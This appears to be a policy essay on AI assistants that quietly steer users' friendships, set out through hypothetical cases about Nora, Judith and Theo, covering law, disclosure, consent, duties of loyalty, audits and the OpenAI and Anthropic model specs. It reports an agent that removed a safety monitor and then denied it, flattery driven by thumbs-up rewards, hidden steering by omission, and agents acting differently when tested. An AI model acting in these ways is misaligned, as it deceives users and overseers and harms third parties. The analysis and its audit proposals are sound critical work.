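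The hidden goal is harder to challenge under American law. If the app advertises that it puts users' best matches first, the FTC could call that claim deceptive. If it promises only "people you may like", its failure to mention viewing time is harder to challenge. In the EU and China, the company has disclosure duties even if it makes no misleading claim. But neither requires it to rank people in Amira's interest, so the company can keep its goal if it describes that goal accurately.

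The law barely covers what happened to Marta and Ruth. Marta might complain that the provider promised to keep her in touch with friends, or that she should have been able to see and change how it sorted her messages. Ruth cannot make either complaint, because she is not a customer. Harm to Ruth could count under the manipulation ban, but an authority would need to find a manipulative or deceptive technique, and failing to remind someone hardly qualifies. A person can also let a friendship lapse without breaking any law, but Marta never decided to do so.

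### Why revealing AI does not reveal steering

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act and the American chatbot laws mainly require companies to tell users when they are talking to an AI. Article 27 of the DSA and China's 2022 rules require companies to explain how software chooses what people see. A company can meet one requirement without giving users the information required by the other. For example, an AI companion can permanently display an "I am an AI" label while trying to keep users talking whenever they say goodbye, and an app can publish a detailed account of its ranking but still fill the list with personas it doesn't identify as AI.

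Identifying the AI is the right remedy when people are deceived about who they are talking to, as Paul was. It helps much less when the problem is the AI's advice. Leila already knew she was talking to a chatbot, but she didn't know that it tended to take her side.

The expectation that agents name whom they act for goes a little further, because people can sometimes guess an agent's aim from that. But it applies only when the agent makes contact, and it doesn't cover the agent's purpose. Suppose Marta did want to end the friendship, and told her agent to reply to Ruth politely but never agree to meet. The agent could introduce itself as Marta's AI assistant in every message, as the guidelines recommend, and Ruth might still spend another year suggesting dates.

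## Proposed limits on AI agents that act between people

The law offers little protection when an AI agent causes a friendship to lapse, so stronger protection would require new rules or different choices by developers. To compare the proposals, suppose Nora has an AI assistant that reads her messages and manages her calendar. It often books dinners with her friend Theo but tends to leave invitations from another friend, Judith, unanswered until the date has passed. Nora never asked for this, and the assistant's developer didn't plan it.

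Every night the company asks Nora to rate her mood out of ten, and it trains the assistant to raise the average. She gives an 8 after dinner with Theo, a 7 after an evening at home and a 6 after seeing Judith, whose husband is seriously ill. Suppose Nora has twelve free evenings a month and used to split them equally among the three, for an average of 7. If the assistant books Theo for six and leaves her at home for the other six, the average rises to 7.5. An evening at home scores higher than one with Judith, but Nora might say, if asked, that Judith is the friend she would least like to lose.

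A real chatbot went wrong in a similar way in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's own rules discouraged flattery. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that the company blamed this partly on an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' approval of a reply was a poor guide to whether it had helped them, much as Nora's mood at bedtime is to which friends matter to her.

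### How much to disclose

The company could disclose the steering in four degrees of detail.

| What the company discloses | What Nora learns | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| That steering occurs | The assistant influences whom she sees | Why it favours anyone |
| Its goal | It tries to raise her mood ratings | That Judith is losing out |
| Each instance | It let Judith's invitation for Friday lapse | Whether Friday was part of a pattern |
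| A record to inspect later | It accepted 16 of Theo's 20 invitations and 2 of Judith's 14 | What Judith made of the silence |

Just knowing the goal would give Nora some control. She could start rating an evening with Judith an 8 if she was glad she went, even if she came home sad. Her ratings would then track her mood less closely but be a better guide to what she wants.

A practical objection to notices about each instance is that people ignore constant notices. Many participants in the nudge experiments failed to take in even one. If the assistant handles 30 messages a day and explains each decision, Nora will receive 900 explanations a month and will soon stop reading them.

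Advocates of disclosure can reply that only some decisions need a notice. OpenAI takes this approach in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed. Similarly, Nora's assistant could send routine replies without asking but check with her before letting a friend's invitation lapse.

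Nora can ignore a record until she wants it, and it can reveal a pattern that separate notices would hide. Each lapsed invitation might come with a reasonable explanation, such as an early meeting the next day or a late night the day before, and only the totals show that Judith's invitations nearly always lapse.

The record should not depend on the agent's own account of what it did. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Separate software could log when each invitation arrived and what happened to it. The log could leave out the text of the messages, since Judith meant what she wrote about her husband's illness only for Nora.

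### Whose consent

Nora might have good reasons to agree to this kind of steering. After a hard year, she could want a few months of easy company. But if the assistant asked her permission at sign-up, she would probably accept without reading, and she wouldn't yet know what it meant for Judith. It should instead ask when it has detected the pattern: "You rate your evenings with Theo higher than those with Judith. Should I give his invitations priority?" Nora could then say no, or say yes until the summer.

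OpenAI's rules support asking the user. KIberblick reports that, under these rules, models should distinguish what a user has said from what the models have inferred, and should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference.

A stricter rule would also require Judith's consent, since the steering affects her friendship as much as Nora's. But this would give her a veto over how Nora spends her evenings. People often see less of their friends without asking permission, and they aren't expected to ask. The request could also hurt Judith, since few people would enjoy being asked to let software rank them against a friend's other friends.

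Judith could have more limited rights that don't depend on her permission. The assistant should not lie to her, and she should have some way to reach Nora directly, perhaps by marking a message as one that Nora must see herself. This option would become useless if everyone marked every message, but Nora could restrict it to people she chose.

Judith also has a claim over how the assistant uses what she confides. In a similar example from OpenAI's rules on context, a user tells the model that she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to colleagues. The message must not reveal the pregnancy, because information should stay in the setting where it belongs. This principle protects Judith if the assistant might repeat her news to Theo, but it less clearly stops the assistant from privately using the news to predict that an evening with her will be sad.

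*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, comes close to this middle position. It distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should follow and for whom it acts, from other people, whose interests it should still take into account. Judith would be in the second group, so she could not give the assistant orders, but it would have to consider the harm to her when deciding how to treat her invitations. The document leaves the model to judge how much that harm should count.

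### A duty of loyalty

Disclosure and consent leave Nora to protect herself. A duty of loyalty would require the company to act in her interests even if she wasn't paying attention.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies resemble doctors and lawyers, because people have to trust them with sensitive information and cannot easily check what they do with it. He concluded that these companies should owe their users similar duties. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader rule that would forbid companies to use people's data, or design their products, in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trust them.

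The comparison with a lawyer fits Nora's assistant better than it fits a social network, because the assistant acts for her. A duty of loyalty would clearly stop it from favouring Theo because he likes restaurants that pay the company a commission. The mood ratings are a harder case, because the company could sincerely argue that pleasant evenings are in Nora's interest. But she also has an interest in still having Judith as a friend in ten years, and a duty of loyalty does not settle which interest should come first.

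Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that company directors already owe a duty to shareholders, and that it is hard to see how they could also be loyal to users when the company makes money by keeping those users online. A doctor, by contrast, does not normally earn more by making patients compulsive. They also thought the proposed duty was vague, and feared it would distract lawmakers from more direct remedies, such as breaking up dominant companies or restricting their business models.

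Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders. This answers the objection about company law well, but the one about incentives less well. A company that sells more subscriptions when users report good moods will keep finding reasons to believe that loyalty requires keeping users in a good mood. The conflict should be milder if Nora pays for the assistant than if advertisers do, though it doesn't disappear.

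Researchers who study AI agents have since taken up the idea. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Mark Riedl and Deven Desai compare software agents with human agents, such as brokers, who act for a client. They find that computer scientists have worked hard on getting an agent to do what its user wants, but have given much less attention to loyalty and to the other people the agent deals with, both central to the law on human agents. Also in 2025, Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab began Loyal Agents, a project on how to build agents that serve consumers' interests.

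Loyalty becomes complicated when several parties direct the same model. Claude takes instructions from users and from operators, the businesses that build products on it. In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to follow an operator's reasonable product decisions without demanding a justification. If Nora's assistant ran on Claude, its maker could tell the model to give priority to evenings that raise her mood, and this might look like a reasonable product decision. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. It would be hard to tell from this instruction alone that it had crossed that line.

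An assistant's loyalty to Nora also does not protect Judith. If Nora had grown tired of Judith, a perfectly loyal assistant would help Nora avoid her.

### Banning certain methods

A ban on particular methods would protect both women, whatever the assistant's goal. Proposed bans usually cover lying, exploiting loneliness and cutting users off from other people. China's rules on human-like AI and Washington State's law on chatbots for minors already contain versions of such a ban.

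The assistant would break such a ban if it told Judith that Nora was working on Friday when Nora's calendar was empty, chose a moment when Nora was lonely to press her into another dinner with Theo, or disparaged Judith until Nora no longer wanted to see her. In each case, an investigator could find the evidence in the messages. The company could not excuse itself by claiming a good purpose, which is an advantage over the duty of loyalty.

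In the example, however, the assistant does none of these things. It answers late or not at all. A list of forbidden methods easily misses harm by omission, which accounts for most of the damage an assistant can do to a friendship. Lawmakers could also ban assistants from withholding personal messages or letting invitations expire without the user's knowledge. The ban would need exceptions for spam and for people the user has blocked, but those are easy to write.

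Isolation is hard to define. Suppose Nora, who uses an AI assistant, used to spend eight evenings a month with Theo or Judith and now spends six, all with Theo. She may have needed the rest. A rule based only on how many people she sees would penalize an assistant that helped her recover from exhaustion. A rule based on why the assistant reduced her contact with someone would be better, but applying it requires evidence about how the software works.

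Any ban also has to cover what an agent does indirectly or by delegating. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) notes a new instruction that OpenAI's models should not get around prohibitions in these ways. Without such a rule, Nora's assistant could have another agent lie for it.

### User control and outside audits

Nora could also set the goal herself, since only she can decide what her friendships are for. She might tell the assistant to accept Judith's invitations at least once a month, even when she is tired, or to stop using her mood ratings.

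Most people leave settings at their defaults, and a setting may do less than it appears to. If the company keeps rewarding the assistant for good moods, the assistant may book one dinner with Judith and arrange nothing else with her for the rest of the month. Nora cannot check what the company rewards.

Outside auditors could test whether an assistant uses mood ratings to choose between a user's friends, without seeing the company's code. They could set up 200 test accounts, each with two invented friends who send equally warm invitations at similar times. In each account, they would choose one friend at random and report a mood of 6 after evenings with that friend and 8 after evenings with the other. If, after three months, the assistant was accepting 80% of invitations from the friends linked to the higher ratings and 40% from the others, the ratings must have caused nearly all of the gap.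 The auditors could then change the user settings on the test accounts and see whether the gap closed.

An agent might behave better if it detected the test. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's rule that its models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. If models follow this rule, their behaviour in tests should be a better guide to how they treat real people. Auditors can't assume that models follow it, so they would also want to inspect records from real users who had agreed to share them.

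### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Several of the spec's rules relate to steering.

OpenAI (2025) pledged in an earlier version not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the new version keeps these "red lines" unchanged.

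In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI wrote that its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it later added a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Nora's assistant might comply with these rules if they are read literally, because the company behind it rewards neither revenue nor time. It would violate another passage, which warns that a model undermines people's agency if it privately decides what they really want. The model may raise things the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. The assistant did this when it left Judith unanswered on the basis of Nora's ratings.

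OpenAI is less firm about users' other relationships. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company's value of care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social norms. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 it also clarified its principles on appropriate relational interactions for teenagers. But in October it moved the rule on controlling side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he also reported the AI model Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Judith's fourteen invitations are a difficult case, unlike the pregnant user's message to her colleagues.

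Anthropic's constitution, by Askell and colleagues, asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life. Claude should also give weight to her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest. It should have no hidden agenda and should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. The constitution treats reluctance to disclose an influence as a warning sign. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than on fixed rules, which could help in a case as unusual as Nora's but makes violations harder to identify.

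Both documents govern the model but not everything that a company builds around it, which leaves a large gap. Suppose the maker of Nora's assistant uses a separate program that scores incoming messages and passes on only those likely to lead to a good mood. The language model would never receive Judith's invitations, so it could follow every rule and still help to end the friendship. OpenAI also limits some of its promises, including openness about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, to its own consumer products such as ChatGPT. It encourages but does not require other developers to follow them.

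The models also do not always follow the rules. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and promises to report the differences in the documents it publishes with new models. OpenAI has tested its models on difficult prompts written for each principle, and reported in 2025 that the models were improving.

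Outsiders have also begun to check whether models follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* turned developers' published rules into test prompts and used AI models, including the developers' own, to judge the replies. Across 16 models from six developers, it found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Using a developer's own model as the judge is a clever way to set a minimum standard, since the developer can hardly complain that the judge misread its rules, but the judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging. The method also tests replies to prompts, while Nora's assistant does harm through small delays over many months. A test for that kind of harm would look more like the audit with invented friends.

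Standards for AI model specs are still at an early stage. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers have had little independent guidance on writing them.

### Tact, and agreeing to be surprised

Strict limits would also rule out some steering that people value. Go-betweens have long kept quiet about part of what they do. A host who seats two single friends together seldom tells them why, because it would make them self-conscious. If Nora is too tired for company, a tactful friend will tell Judith only that Nora can't come this week. An assistant that had to explain itself to everyone would tell Judith, accurately but cruelly, that her troubles lower Nora's mood ratings.

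The company can avoid this by disclosing different things to different people. Nora should be able to learn everything about how the assistant treats her friends, while Judith is entitled to honesty but not to an explanation. Anthropic asks Claude not to tell even white lies, which is a higher standard of honesty than most hosts follow, but Claude could still decline an invitation without giving a reason.

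The comparison with a host can justify secrecy only to a limited extent. The host arranges one dinner and has to face both guests if it goes badly, whereas the company applies one goal to all its users at once.

Some people might prefer not to know when they are being steered. Suppose Nora tells her assistant, "For the next six months, help me run into people I might like, but don't tell me which meetings you arranged." She knows that the assistant will steer her and why, and only gives up being told about each instance. This is much better than OkCupid's secrecy. It is also more specific than the general permission that Alex Goldman suggested the site could have requested, because Nora has named the purpose and set an end date. She could also rule out lies and ask for the full record at the end.

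Her agreement still leaves three problems. She can't object to a particular meeting if she doesn't know that the assistant arranged it, so she can only cancel the whole scheme. She may also become suspicious of chance meetings. If the assistant arranged two of the twenty new acquaintances she makes, she has reason to wonder about all twenty. Finally, she has agreed only to the goal that was described to her. If she asked for people she might like, she hasn't agreed to let the company choose people likely to raise her ratings instead.

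A further difficulty is that the other person may not have agreed to be matched this way. Suppose the assistant books Nora into a pottery class because a man called Victor goes there. Victor believes they met by chance, and Nora cannot agree to the deception on his behalf. The company could solve this by arranging meetings only between people who have both joined the scheme. Both would then know that any new acquaintance might be the result of it, and would have accepted that in return for the chance of a pleasant surprise. Undisclosed matchmaking then seems acceptable, and perhaps not very different from asking friends to look for someone you might like.

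The conditions do not cover people outside the scheme, such as Judith. If the assistant keeps Nora's Fridays free for the pottery class by letting Judith's invitations lapse, it is doing something to Judith that neither Nora nor Victor agreed to and that Judith would have no reason to suspect.
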